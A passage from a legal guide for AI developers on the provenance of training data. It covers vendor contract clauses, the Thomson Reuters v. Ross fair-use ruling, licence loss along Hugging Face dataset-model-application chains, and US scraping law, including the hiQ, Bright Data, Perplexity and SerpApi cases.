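Copies of the upstream contracts are better evidence, because the buyer can read the grant of rights instead of taking the vendor's word for it. Greene told de Cordova that vendors had handed over their supplier contracts "in some instances", with the prices blacked out. The rest of the contract should show that the vendor may buy the data and resell it for the fund's intended use. For a developer that use is training, and a general right to "distribute" or "sublicense" may not make clear whether training is allowed. If the supplier also bought the data, the buyer needs the supplier's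 purchase contract too, which the vendor may never have seen. Contracts also don't show whether the parties kept to them, as with App Annie, whose terms of service looked fine.

Flow-down terms require the vendor to impose the buyer's conditions on its suppliers and subcontractors, and to make them impose the same conditions on theirs. A developer that commissions worked answers might forbid the use of certain websites, require each worker to record the sources consulted, and insist that these rules apply to every freelancer. The rules are hard to enforce because the developer usually has no contract with a subcontractor that ignores them and can act only against the vendor. The developer may not even know that the subcontractor exists, so the clause should also require the vendor to name its subcontractors and get approval before adding one.

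An audit right, which lets the buyer inspect the vendor's records, is probably the hardest clause to get. Investment firms resist when data vendors ask to audit them, and Lowenstein Sandler advises vendors to settle for a promise of reasonable cooperation if they suspect a breach. The firms object partly on grounds of information security, and a data vendor that holds other customers' files could raise much the same objection with an AI developer. A narrower right may be easier to agree. For example, the developer could pick 200 delivered items at random and give the vendor ten days to produce the source and the permission for each. The vendor then can't choose its best examples, and it doesn't have to give anyone access to its servers. But even if the vendor's own files are in perfect order, an audit reveals little about suppliers whose paperwork the vendor accepted without checking.

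An indemnity is a vendor's promise to cover the buyer's losses from specified claims, and its value depends on the vendor's finances. Suppose a vendor with $3 million in the bank sells a dataset for $400,000 and agrees to cover any copyright claim, and rights holders then win $20 million from the developer. The vendor pays what it has and goes bankrupt, and the developer pays the other $17 million. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at the purchase price, the developer recovers only $400,000. Very few data vendors could have covered a settlement as large as Anthropic's over pirated books. Insurance, a guarantee from a parent company, or holding back part of the price for a few years can reduce the shortfall, though not for claims of that size.

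Investment firms also have reason to want more than an indemnity for intellectual property claims, because a payment from the vendor does not resolve a regulator's accusations. Lowenstein Sandler counts claims over misappropriated data among these firms' most significant risks, since they can lead to accusations of poor internal procedures or, in the worst case, insider trading.

A duty to notify requires the vendor to tell the buyer if something goes wrong after the sale, such as a lawsuit, a complaint from a supplier, or the discovery that some consent was missing. Funds want prompt notice and a chance to repeat their checks at least once a year, so Lowenstein Sandler tells vendors to be ready to give up automatic renewals. The vendor can only report problems it knows about, and it has a commercial reason not to look for them quickly. A developer may also receive the notice after training,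 but if it has recorded which deliveries went into which models, it can still keep the affected files out of the next model.

Only the upstream contracts and the audit are likely to expose a defect before training. The warranty and the indemnity mostly give the buyer somebody to sue later, though they can also help during the negotiation. If a vendor will describe its rights on the telephone but won't sign an unqualified warranty about them, it may not be sure it has them.

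Greene also recommends inspecting the data when it arrives. Greene told de Cordova that a fund that finds personal information the vendor promised to leave out can delete it and log the deletion, or move it to a separate server that only legal, compliance and IT staff can open. Deletion is awkward for funds because the law requires them to keep certain records. A developer that finds unlicensed material has the same choice, and the separate server is better if the developer may later have to show what it received and what it did about it.

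### How Westlaw's headnotes reached Ross

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto started Ross Intelligence as an entry in an IBM competition. Their company built a search engine that took a legal question in plain language and returned relevant passages from judicial opinions, without generating any text of its own. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves gives this history in the Third Circuit's opinion of 29 September 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*.

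Ross had about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns, but it had no examples from which a program could learn what a good answer looks like. Its competitor Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters, had plenty, because its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarises. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross asked for a licence, was turned down, and then got the content through another company, LegalEase Solutions.

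LegalEase and its subcontractor, Morae Global, wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross. Each memo asked a legal question and answered it with four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the drafters graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters built questions from thousands of Westlaw headnotes because this was "an easy way" to frame them. The passages they graded as great were most often those Westlaw had linked to the same headnote, so the memos reproduced much of the matching done by Westlaw's editors as well as their wording. Ross's program then learned from the memos which passages respond well to which questions.

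A developer that received only the memos would have seen questions, passages and grades, but not where the questions came from. The trial court compared the memo questions with the headnotes and the opinions to establish the copying. An expert for Ross had identified 2,830 headnotes whose memo questions closely resembled them but differed considerably from the opinions. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who ruled on the headnotes without a trial, reviewed them and concluded that for 2,243 no reasonable juror could deny the copying. Frankfurt Kurnit quotes Bibas as calling himself "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes" and so well placed to judge the similarity.

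Ross could not have made that comparison on delivery without access to the headnotes. But it could have asked LegalEase what the drafters were working from and required them to record the source of each question. It could also have barred the drafters from using Westlaw and told them to work from the opinions Ross already had.

### A question the court did not decide

On appeal, Ross did not contest that LegalEase and Morae Global had copied Westlaw headnotes, or that their acts were attributable to Ross. Judge Montgomery-Reeves records both points in a footnote. The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether a buyer of training data is responsible for its suppliers' copying. The appeal covered only the two questions the trial court had sent up, whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair. It did not cover Thomson Reuters's claim that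 Ross had interfered with a contract.

Commentary can easily blur this point, but *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's detailed account of the opinion, gets it right: "The labeling was outsourced. ROSS didn't argue that the liability had been." Neither a rights holder's lawyer nor a developer's can cite the ruling as authority on whether commissioning data makes the customer responsible for how the contractor produced it.

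The gap gives developers little protection. A company that loads a file of copied text into its own training system makes its own copies, so it may face a claim even if a court held only the contractor responsible for the contractor's copying. The ruling also does not depend on any promise LegalEase made to Ross. Such a promise could have helped Ross recover money from LegalEase, but it would have given no defence against Thomson Reuters.

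The timing of an indemnity matters as well. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation. The appeal court ruled five years after the closure, so an indemnity that paid out only after a final judgment would have come much too late for a company in that position. A small buyer needs a vendor that is willing and able to pay for lawyers from the start.

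### Why fair use failed

Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In 2023, Judge Bibas largely refused to decide the Thomson Reuters case without a jury because the facts were in dispute, but he reconsidered and ruled for Thomson Reuters in February 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. The Third Circuit's decision on appeal was the first by a US appeals court on AI training and fair use, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

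Before considering fair use, the court had to decide whether Thomson Reuters had a valid copyright in its headnotes. Copyright protects only original expression, and nobody disputed that the judges' opinions were free to use. But the editors had chosen which point each headnote would make, which facts to include, and how to word it briefly and accurately. The court found enough of a "creative spark" in those choices, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports. It left open whether a headnote that copied a judge's words exactly would qualify, because none of the 2,243 headnotes copied them exactly.

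The court decided the case mainly on the purpose of Ross's use. Ross argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross used them only to train a program and never showed them to anybody. The court accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference. But both companies used the headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, so Ross's use was, in a phrase that Brinsa quotes, "minimally transformative, at best".

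Ross relied on older cases that had allowed copying for a new purpose. Google scanned whole libraries and won, but its search tool did not replace reading the books and could even lead people to buy them. Ross, by contrast, wanted to replace Westlaw and compared itself with Westlaw in its advertising. Courts in several software cases had also excused copying that a programmer needed in order to reach unprotected parts of a program or make two programs work together. Ross didn't need the headnotes, since it could have written its questions from its ten million opinions. The court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying", which matters for contractors who are paid by the item and work to a deadline, because they may be tempted to copy to save time.

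The remaining factors gave Ross little help. The headnotes were published and mostly factual, which counted slightly in its favour. Ross argued that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That would be about 22,000, close to the 25,000 Ross has cited elsewhere; the 2,243 alone are 0.008%. The court replied that Ross had taken more than it needed and that each headnote was a complete work. It also found that Ross was building a market substitute for Westlaw.

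Ross had also tried to get into Westlaw itself. According to a court footnote that Brinsa summarises, Ross used the login of a law firm that had invested in it, despite being told that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while posing as a lawyer in solo practice, and another used a student account while hiding that he worked for a competitor. The court doubted how much good faith still matters in fair use, but counted these acts against Ross to the extent that it does. A developer's own emails about a source it could not license can also surface in court.

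### Objections to the ruling

The main criticism concerns the merger doctrine. If an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright does not protect the expression, because that would in effect give somebody ownership of the idea. A rule of law is an idea, and a writer has few ways to summarise one in a single sentence. Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to reach readers widely, argues in the group's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got merger wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Ross made a related objection to the lower court's ruling. In a filing quoted by Law360, it said that under Bibas's reasoning a sentence has no copyright inside a judicial opinion but gains it once an editor lifts it out, and that "[t]his is wrong".

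Westlaw's instructions give the critics some support because they leave editors little freedom. Editors are to keep a headnote within 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language. However, Ross's point about lifted sentences is weaker against the headnotes at issue, because Bibas kept only those where the memo question was very unlike the opinion. The merger point still holds, because two editors can word a rule differently even when there are only a handful of sensible ways to state it. If the critics are right, developers could safely use much short factual writing, including captions, abstracts and definitions. If the court is right, developers need separate permission to use an editor's summary of a free document, because the summary has an owner even though the document does not.

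Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). The Supreme Court accepts only a small share of such requests.

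Opinions differ on how far the ruling reaches into generative AI. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, takes a broad view in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But the court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and a chatbot that writes letters and recipes competes less directly with a publisher's archive than Ross did with Westlaw. The court's reasoning about purpose could still matter for a narrower product, such as a medical assistant trained on a medical publisher's summaries and sold to the same hospitals. A developer that commissions data for a specialist product should therefore identify the company whose customers the product will serve, and keep that company's material away from the contractors.

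### Public datasets, where a label replaces the contract

Anyone who downloads a dataset from a hub gets a licence label instead of the clauses above. The uploader chooses the label from a list or types it in. Nobody signs anything or promises to tell the people who downloaded the data if the label proves wrong.

Most of the popular labels point to a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache-2.0, which lets people reuse the material for almost any purpose if they keep the licence text and copyright notices. These licences were written for software, and their standard wording disclaims any warranty that the material is free of other people's rights. A developer that relies on an MIT label therefore gets no such warranty from the licence, even if the uploader did everything correctly.

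The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project led by Shayne Longpre, was among the first to audit these labels on a large scale. It found that many datasets had no explicit licence documentation, and that hubs listed some datasets under more permissive terms than their creators had chosen, which Longpre and colleagues called licence laundering. The audits compared each dataset's label with its source. They did not trace licences into the models and applications built on the data, or check whether the files a licence requires were there.

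*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a study from Queen's University in Canada, linked datasets and models on Hugging Face to applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. It identified 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels. A scanner then checked each item's files for the full licence text and a copyright notice. Of 1,015 datasets, 96.5% had no licence text and 2.3% had both the text and the notice. Among the GitHub applications, 74.2% had both.

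The contrast with GitHub suggests that licence files are missing on Hugging Face more out of habit than bad faith. Software developers have been putting licence files in their projects for decades, and tools check for them. On Hugging Face, a label in the description seems to be considered enough. Existing notices are also seldom passed on. Of the models trained on a dataset with a proper notice, 27.59% kept the notice, and only 5.75% of applications kept the notice of a properly documented model.

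A dataset without a licence file may still come with permission to use it. A university researcher who labels her own dataset MIT but forgets to attach the licence text has made her intention plain, and she seems unlikely to sue somebody who relies on the label. There is still a legal risk, because the text contains the permission and its conditions, and someone who breaks the conditions may lose the permission. A court in Milan reached that conclusion about one open-source software licence. The more practical worry for a developer is that the label is its only evidence of permission, and without a named rights holder it has nobody to ask.

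### How licences change along the chain

The same group's second paper, published in July, measured what happens to the licence label. Jewitt and colleagues began with the datasets declared as training data for models on Hugging Face. They searched GitHub for programs that load those models, and parsed the code to confirm that each program did. This gave them 294,012 candidate chains, each with one dataset, one model and one application. They dropped the chains in which no application used the model directly, then those with a licence name they could not classify, leaving 232,270.

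They sorted the licences into seven categories by what each requires. Permissive licences impose few conditions. Sharealike and copyleft licences require anyone who adapts the material to release the result under the same terms. Some Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use or changes, and licences written for machine learning forbid particular uses, such as surveillance. Public domain dedications waive the owner's rights. The last category, "unknown", covers everything with no usable licence information.

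As the Books3 case suggested, much of the trouble starts with datasets that have no licence. An unlicensed item appears somewhere in 62.3% of the chains, and later licences usually hide the gap. Where the dataset had no licence, the model had a definite one in 88.8% of chains. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset fed a licensed model. The Pile, a large text collection, reached 2,139 applications in this way, and BookCorpus, a collection of books, reached 1,695. A developer could therefore remove much of the risk by investigating a few dozen well-known datasets properly, once, and sharing the results among its teams.

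Lost restrictions were a bigger problem than missing licences. In the 87,639 chains where every item had a declared licence, the permissive category survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every category that imposes real obligations survived less than 7% of the time. Sharealike terms applied at the start of 15,678 chains and remained at the end of 739. Of the 4,849 chains that began with the Wikipedia dataset, which has both copyleft and sharealike terms, 86 kept both. Permissive labels replaced nearly all the lost restrictions.

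Model makers drop licence terms more often than application makers do. About 65% of licence categories were kept from dataset to model, compared with 86% from model to application. Licences written for machine learning are an exception, with more than half kept at the first step but only 4.2% at the second. Of the 321 applications with a declared licence that use StarCoder, a code-writing model with a licence of this kind, 314 dropped its terms. Perhaps application developers are used to software licences that don't cover surveillance or medical decisions, and don't think to check for such terms.

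The high figure for permissive licences may not show that developers follow dataset licences. If most developers put a permissive label on whatever they publish, a permissive dataset will usually end up in a permissive application even if nobody reads the dataset's licence. Jewitt and colleagues note that a label lost at the model can reappear at the application by coincidence. The 95.1% and the figures under 7% may well both result from this habit of permissive labelling, which does no damage when the original terms were permissive.

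The study covers only the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face whose training data is declared. People who declare it may be more careful about licences than those who don't, in which case the problem is worse than the study found, or they may differ in some other way. The study also over-represents popular models and datasets, takes the licence labels as people entered them, and misses any application that isn't in GitHub's code search. The researchers counted labels such as "other" as unknown, though some may refer to a real licence that a program could not identify.

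One popular model can also weigh heavily in the totals, because each combination of dataset, model and application counts as a separate chain. The paper's first example is a model with 21 declared datasets and 1,656 applications, which can produce as many as 34,776 chains, or 15% of the sample. The 62.3% therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that a randomly chosen model has an unlicensed dataset behind it.

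The researchers also assume that a dataset's terms should pass to a model trained on it, which is contested. If a model is not an adaptation of its training data, or if the training was fair use, a developer may be entitled to drop a sharealike licence, and some of the recorded losses would not be breaches. That would make the finding less serious for a due diligence team. But whether the developer was entitled to change the label or didn't notice the old one, a reader of the new label can't tell what terms applied upstream.

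### Working back from one label

The model with 21 datasets is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. People use it in search tools and for sorting text. Its licence label is Apache-2.0. Somebody who checks only that label will conclude that any company can use the model in a commercial product if it keeps the notices.

To go one link further, the checker opens the model's page and looks up each declared dataset. Jewitt and colleagues did this and found that nine have no declared licence. The rights in those nine stay with whoever created them, so the model's publishers could not have passed on a permission they never received. Another three have sharealike terms, which require anyone who adapts the data to offer the result on the same conditions. Apache-2.0 has no such requirement. The other nine have other declared licences.

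For the nine datasets without a licence, the checker can look for the original publisher, since the terms may be on a university page or in a paper but missing from the hub. If there are no terms, the checker can write to the publisher and ask. The three sharealike datasets need a lawyer's view on whether a trained model counts as an adaptation, and the answer may differ between a company that only runs the model on its own servers and one that ships it to customers. The nine datasets with a licence also need checking, because an uploader chose each label and may not have owned the data. If one of them was assembled from other datasets, the checker has to repeat the process for each source.

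That is several days' work for a model that takes a minute to download, and few developers of the 1,656 applications are likely to have done it. A company training a new model has the easier option of leaving out the doubtful datasets. If it uses MiniLM unchanged, it gets a model influenced by all 21.

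## Web scraping: what courts allow collectors and their customers to do

A developer that scrapes a page itself asks no one for permission, so it has no vendor's warranty or uploader's licence label. American lawsuits over scraping therefore depend mostly on how the collector reached the page. According to Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi*, scrapers mostly beat website owners' hacking claims over about a decade and then found a defence to their contract claims, so in 2025 Reddit and Google turned to the law against bypassing technical barriers. Whether the copies infringe copyright is a separate question, litigated in other cases.

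### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access one has. A company that loses at least $5,000 in a year through the intrusion can also sue. A website owner has to show that the collector itself accessed its computers and had no right to do so.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was allowed to use a database of licence plates for his work, and he searched it for a private person in return for money. The court decided by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, even though he had a bad reason for looking. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of the computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular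 files or folders, according to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*. Justice Barrett called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", as quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. The court did not settle whether a gate has to be technical or whether a written rule can count as one, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*.

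hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their own staff. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter ordering it to stop and tried to block it. hiQ sued, and in 2017 it won a temporary order that kept LinkedIn from shutting it out. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, upheld that order for the second time in April 2022. According to Fenwick's *HiQ Labs Scrapes by Again*, the court reasoned that because LinkedIn had never restricted access to the public profiles, it could not revoke access merely by sending a letter and trying to block one visitor.

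In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the court was deciding only whether to keep a temporary order in place. It found that hiQ had "raised at least serious questions" about whether its scraping was lawful, according to Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court's Van Buren Decision* (2022). Lawyers often go further and cite the decision as a holding that scraping public data is not hacking, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) does.

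In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit narrowed the law again, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can find products on Amazon for the user. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store, and Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself. Mondaq reports that a trial judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. It held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's own browser had sent every request, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

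The Ninth Circuit warned that its holding covers only "access" under the CFAA, on the record before it (McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The case has gone back to the trial court. Most training data comes from crawlers that run on a developer's or vendor's servers with no user in between, so their operators can't use Perplexity's defence.

For this kind of claim, a developer needs to know whether anyone could have opened the page without a password. It should also keep any letter from a site demanding that it stop scraping. In hiQ's case, such a letter did not bar access to public pages, but it can count heavily for pages behind a login.

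### Contract, and what a login changes

hiQ did well on the hacking question but lost on contract. LinkedIn's User Agreement forbade scraping and fake profiles. According to LexBlog, hiQ had hired freelancers to check profiles by hand, and they used fake accounts. In late 2022 the trial court ruled that the agreement "unambiguously and enforceably" prohibited both practices, a phrase the two companies repeated in their joint filing. LinkedIn won outright on the fake accounts, but the scraping claim might still have needed a trial because LinkedIn's own conduct had given hiQ possible defences.

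The two companies ended the case before trial in December 2022, agreeing that the court should enter a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. According to ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022), hiQ also had to stop scraping and delete all the source code, data and algorithms it had created or obtained in its efforts to scrape LinkedIn. The judgment included a violation of the CFAA, which National Law Review's *LinkedIn's Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment* ties partly to hiQ's use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. These terms have no value as precedent because the parties negotiated them and the court did not decide them after hearing evidence, as Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) points out.

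A site that sues for breach of contract has to show that the collector agreed to its terms and that those terms prohibited what the collector did. People who open an account usually click a button to accept the terms, but someone who only reads public pages usually doesn't, and may never see the link to the terms at the bottom.

Judge Edward Chen, who had also presided over hiQ's case, applied this distinction in January 2024. Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, had Facebook and Instagram accounts and so had accepted Meta's terms. Meta argued that the terms therefore covered all of Bright Data's scraping. Chen read them as governing what people do as users of the service, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Bright Data won the contract claim without a trial, and Meta soon dropped the rest of its case. Because Chen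 ruled on evidence, his decision carries more weight than one that only tested a complaint. However, it depends on how Meta worded its terms, and a site can reword them.

X, formerly Twitter, lost to the same company in May 2024 for a different reason. X's terms plainly banned scraping, but Judge William Alsup dismissed its complaint. He reasoned that X's users own the copyright in their posts and X holds only a licence, so X's attempt to control copying of the posts through state contract and tort law conflicted with federal copyright law. Alsup later let X revive part of the case with more detail about the burden that scraping put on its servers.

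Neither judge gave scrapers a general right to ignore terms of use. Other trial courts need not follow either decision, and the Ninth Circuit noted in the Amazon case that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users. In a separate case, Reddit is suing Anthropic for breach of contract and trespass, among other claims. Trespass here means interfering with somebody's servers. Collectors who lie to get accounts are in the weakest position. In another LinkedIn case, the defendants denied liability but accepted a *Final Judgment on Consent* over allegations that they had used hundreds of fake member accounts, and prepaid debit cards under false names, to get into a paid product.

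A log should therefore record whether the crawler was logged in and, if so, to whose account. It should also include a copy of the terms as they stood that day, because a link would later show only the site's current version.

### Section 1201 and the robots.txt ruling

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 with DVD and software piracy in mind, forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids making or providing tools and services for that purpose. The plaintiff must show that the measure protects a copyrighted work, that it controls access with the copyright owner's authority, and that the defendant circumvented it. The claim concerns access, so it can succeed even if the later copying would have been fair use, although appeals courts disagree about whether the circumvention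 must have some connection to infringement.

The damages are much larger than anything hiQ faced. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that SerpApi, a Texas company Google sued under this section, multiplied the minimum by Google's count of SerpApi's queries and got $7.06 trillion, which implies about 35 billion queries. Damages for smaller collections could also be large. If a vendor bypassed a barrier to reach 100,000 pages and a court counted each page as one act, the range would be $20 million to $250 million. The statute lets a court reduce the award if the defendant proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was breaking the law. A developer that kept a careful file on its vendor could offer it as evidence.

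The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns technology websites, claimed that OpenAI's crawlers had circumvented an access control by ignoring robots.txt. On 15 December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, rejected that claim. Like a sign on a lawn, the file does not stop a program that ignores it. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* describes the ruling as the first of its kind in AI copyright litigation. Other claims in the same litigation went ahead, including claims that the text the models produce infringes copyright.

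A developer should still save the robots.txt file. A site's terms may require visitors to obey it, and European law gives weight to machine-readable opt-outs. The developer's reputation is also at stake, because a site owner who learns that a crawler ignored the file would probably object regardless of how the DMCA applies.

### Google v. SerpApi

SerpApi, a company with about 42 employees, runs automated Google searches and sells the results to customers such as Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity. In January 2025 Google launched SearchGuard, a system that sends a small test to any browser it doesn't recognise. An ordinary browser answers without its user noticing, while a program sending huge numbers of searches usually fails and gets no results. Google says SearchGuard cost it millions of dollars and that SerpApi got past it by disguising automated searches as human ones.

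Google sued in December 2025, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in California, dismissed the complaint on 20 July 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that Google's own wording hurt its case. Google called its results compilations of public information, and said they "often" came with a Knowledge Panel, an information box that "may contain some copyrighted content". SearchGuard does not control access to a copyrighted work when a results page contains nothing copyrighted, and the judge permanently dismissed the part of the case covering such pages.

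The judge let Google try again on licensed pictures and other copyrighted items in the Knowledge Panels. Other people owned these, and Google had alleged no facts showing that the owners had authorised the use of SearchGuard to protect them. Google said its licences to display the images implied this permission, but it had told the court nothing about the terms of those licences.

Google filed a new complaint on 10 August that added licensing terms (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*) and dropped its theories about its Shopping and Maps results (Rijo, 2026, *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*). Google named four sources of authority: its licence from Reddit, an unnamed licensing partner, an unnamed content provider and its own privacy policy. On 9 November Gonzalez Rogers found all four inadequate and dismissed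 the complaint again. She gave Google until 30 November to file a third version; otherwise the dismissal would become final. She did not rule that SerpApi's scraping is lawful (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*).

Google did win some points that matter to buyers of scraped data. The judge accepted that posing as an ordinary browser, changing internet addresses and solving CAPTCHAs can amount to circumvention. She also agreed that a company can sue without owning the copyright, and that a service that gets customers past a barrier can be liable even if it never sells the technology.

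Critics think Google's case has a problem beyond its drafting. To win, Google has to argue that its results are full of other people's copyrighted work, which it collects and displays in bulk. Meredith Rose of Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that campaigns on internet policy, told Ars Technica that Google had "talked themselves into a little bit of a corner", according to Novaknown. Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt also opposes the lawsuit, though he calls SerpApi's behaviour "sketchy".

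### Reddit v. SerpApi, and why the second judge disagreed

Reddit had sued SerpApi, two other scraping companies and Perplexity in New York in October 2025. It accuses the scrapers of taking its users' posts from Google's results pages, so the barrier in its case is also SearchGuard. *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (Bloomberg, 2025) quotes a statement from Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, calling the trade an "industrial-scale 'data laundering' economy". The article also carries replies, including one from the scraper Oxylabs, which said no company should claim ownership of public data that does not belong to it.

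On 31 July 2026, eleven days after the first Google ruling, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's case go ahead. The fullest account is Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*. SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to pages that any human can read. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition door that opens for residents but not for visitors. SerpApi also argued that the snippets in search results are too short for copyright. Engelmayer replied that the rule against protecting short phrases covers names, titles and slogans of a few words, while these snippets ran to several sentences.

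Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they amounted to complaints about copying, which federal copyright law governs. His reasoning resembles Alsup's in X's case. Oddly, a platform that mostly doesn't own its users' posts may be unable to stop scraping through state law, but can perhaps do so through section 1201. Engelmayer also gave weight to a harm that has little to do with sales. Reddit lets people delete their posts, but deleting a post doesn't remove scraped copies, which harms users who have written about addiction, trauma or fertility. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) quotes him as writing that Reddit "epitomizes" the online marketplace for copyrighted works that the DMCA was meant to promote.

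The two July rulings differ partly because the complaints did. Google sued over its search results in general, many of which contain nothing copyrighted, and said only that it held licences. Reddit sued over posts, including tens of thousands that it had written itself. It described the rights its users grant it and the restrictions in its agreement with Google, including requirements to protect the posts from unauthorised access. Pixel Envy's *SerpApi's Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails* reports that Engelmayer wrote that the Google decision was "not to the contrary" for this reason. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that companies with well-documented licences may now be better placed to sue.

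By November this explanation was no longer complete. Google had included its Reddit licence in the new complaint, but Gonzalez Rogers still held that it did not show that the owners of the posts had authorised SearchGuard. Engelmayer had accepted that Reddit plausibly authorised it, reasoning that a copyright holder need only authorise access controls in broad terms, not the particular one. Two federal judges have now reached opposite results on the same licence and barrier. The difference may still come down to who was suing, since Reddit was better placed to describe its agreement with its own users, but an appeal court will probably have to settle the question.

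The disagreement matters a great deal to a company that wants to bypass SearchGuard. It matters much less to a developer that programs its crawlers to stop at any barrier, because the judges disagree about whose work the barrier protects, but both accept that disguising a program to get through can be circumvention.

The ruling lets Reddit's central claims go on to the exchange of evidence, but Reddit has not yet proved any of them (Search Engine World, *Reddit's DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google's Earlier Loss*). Antitrust counterclaims over Reddit's $60 million deal with Google allege that rival search engines such as Bing and DuckDuckGo lost access to Reddit in July 2024 (Rijo (2026), *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*).

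### When the customer counts as a collector

The claim against Perplexity is the most relevant to AI developers because Perplexity was SerpApi's customer. According to Reddit, Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to get snippets of Reddit posts and put them into a database that its AI searches when answering questions. The section 1201 claim depends on how Perplexity got the text, so it would work the same way if Perplexity had put the text into a training set instead.

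Perplexity argued that the law against circumvention does not impose secondary liability (liability for helping someone else break it), and that Reddit could not sue it for merely buying scraped data. It complained of a "daisy chain" between itself and the alleged misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026).

Engelmayer did not need to decide whether a mere buyer is liable, because Reddit had alleged more than buying. Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the search parameters and "conduct[ed] the actual queries itself". Separate parts of section 1201 cover companies that make or provide circumvention tools, as SerpApi allegedly did, and those that use them, as Perplexity allegedly did. He therefore treated Perplexity as a possible direct circumventor. He also let a civil conspiracy claim proceed, on the theory that SerpApi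 and Perplexity had agreed to get around the barrier.

Four days later the Ninth Circuit held, in the Amazon case, that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers itself, because its users had done so. The statutes are different, but in both cases the judges asked who had sent the requests. With the browser, a shopper's own computer sent them, while Reddit says Perplexity sent the searches through SerpApi.

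An AI developer that buys a finished dataset resembles neither. It chose no addresses and ran no queries, so Perplexity's argument about mere buyers may well protect the developer from a section 1201 claim, though no ruling has settled that question. A developer that gives a vendor a list of forums and a daily schedule is closer to what Reddit describes, and one that runs the vendor's tool from its own account is closer still. Contractors can also make a company liable for breach of contract, as happened to hiQ over its freelancers' accounts.

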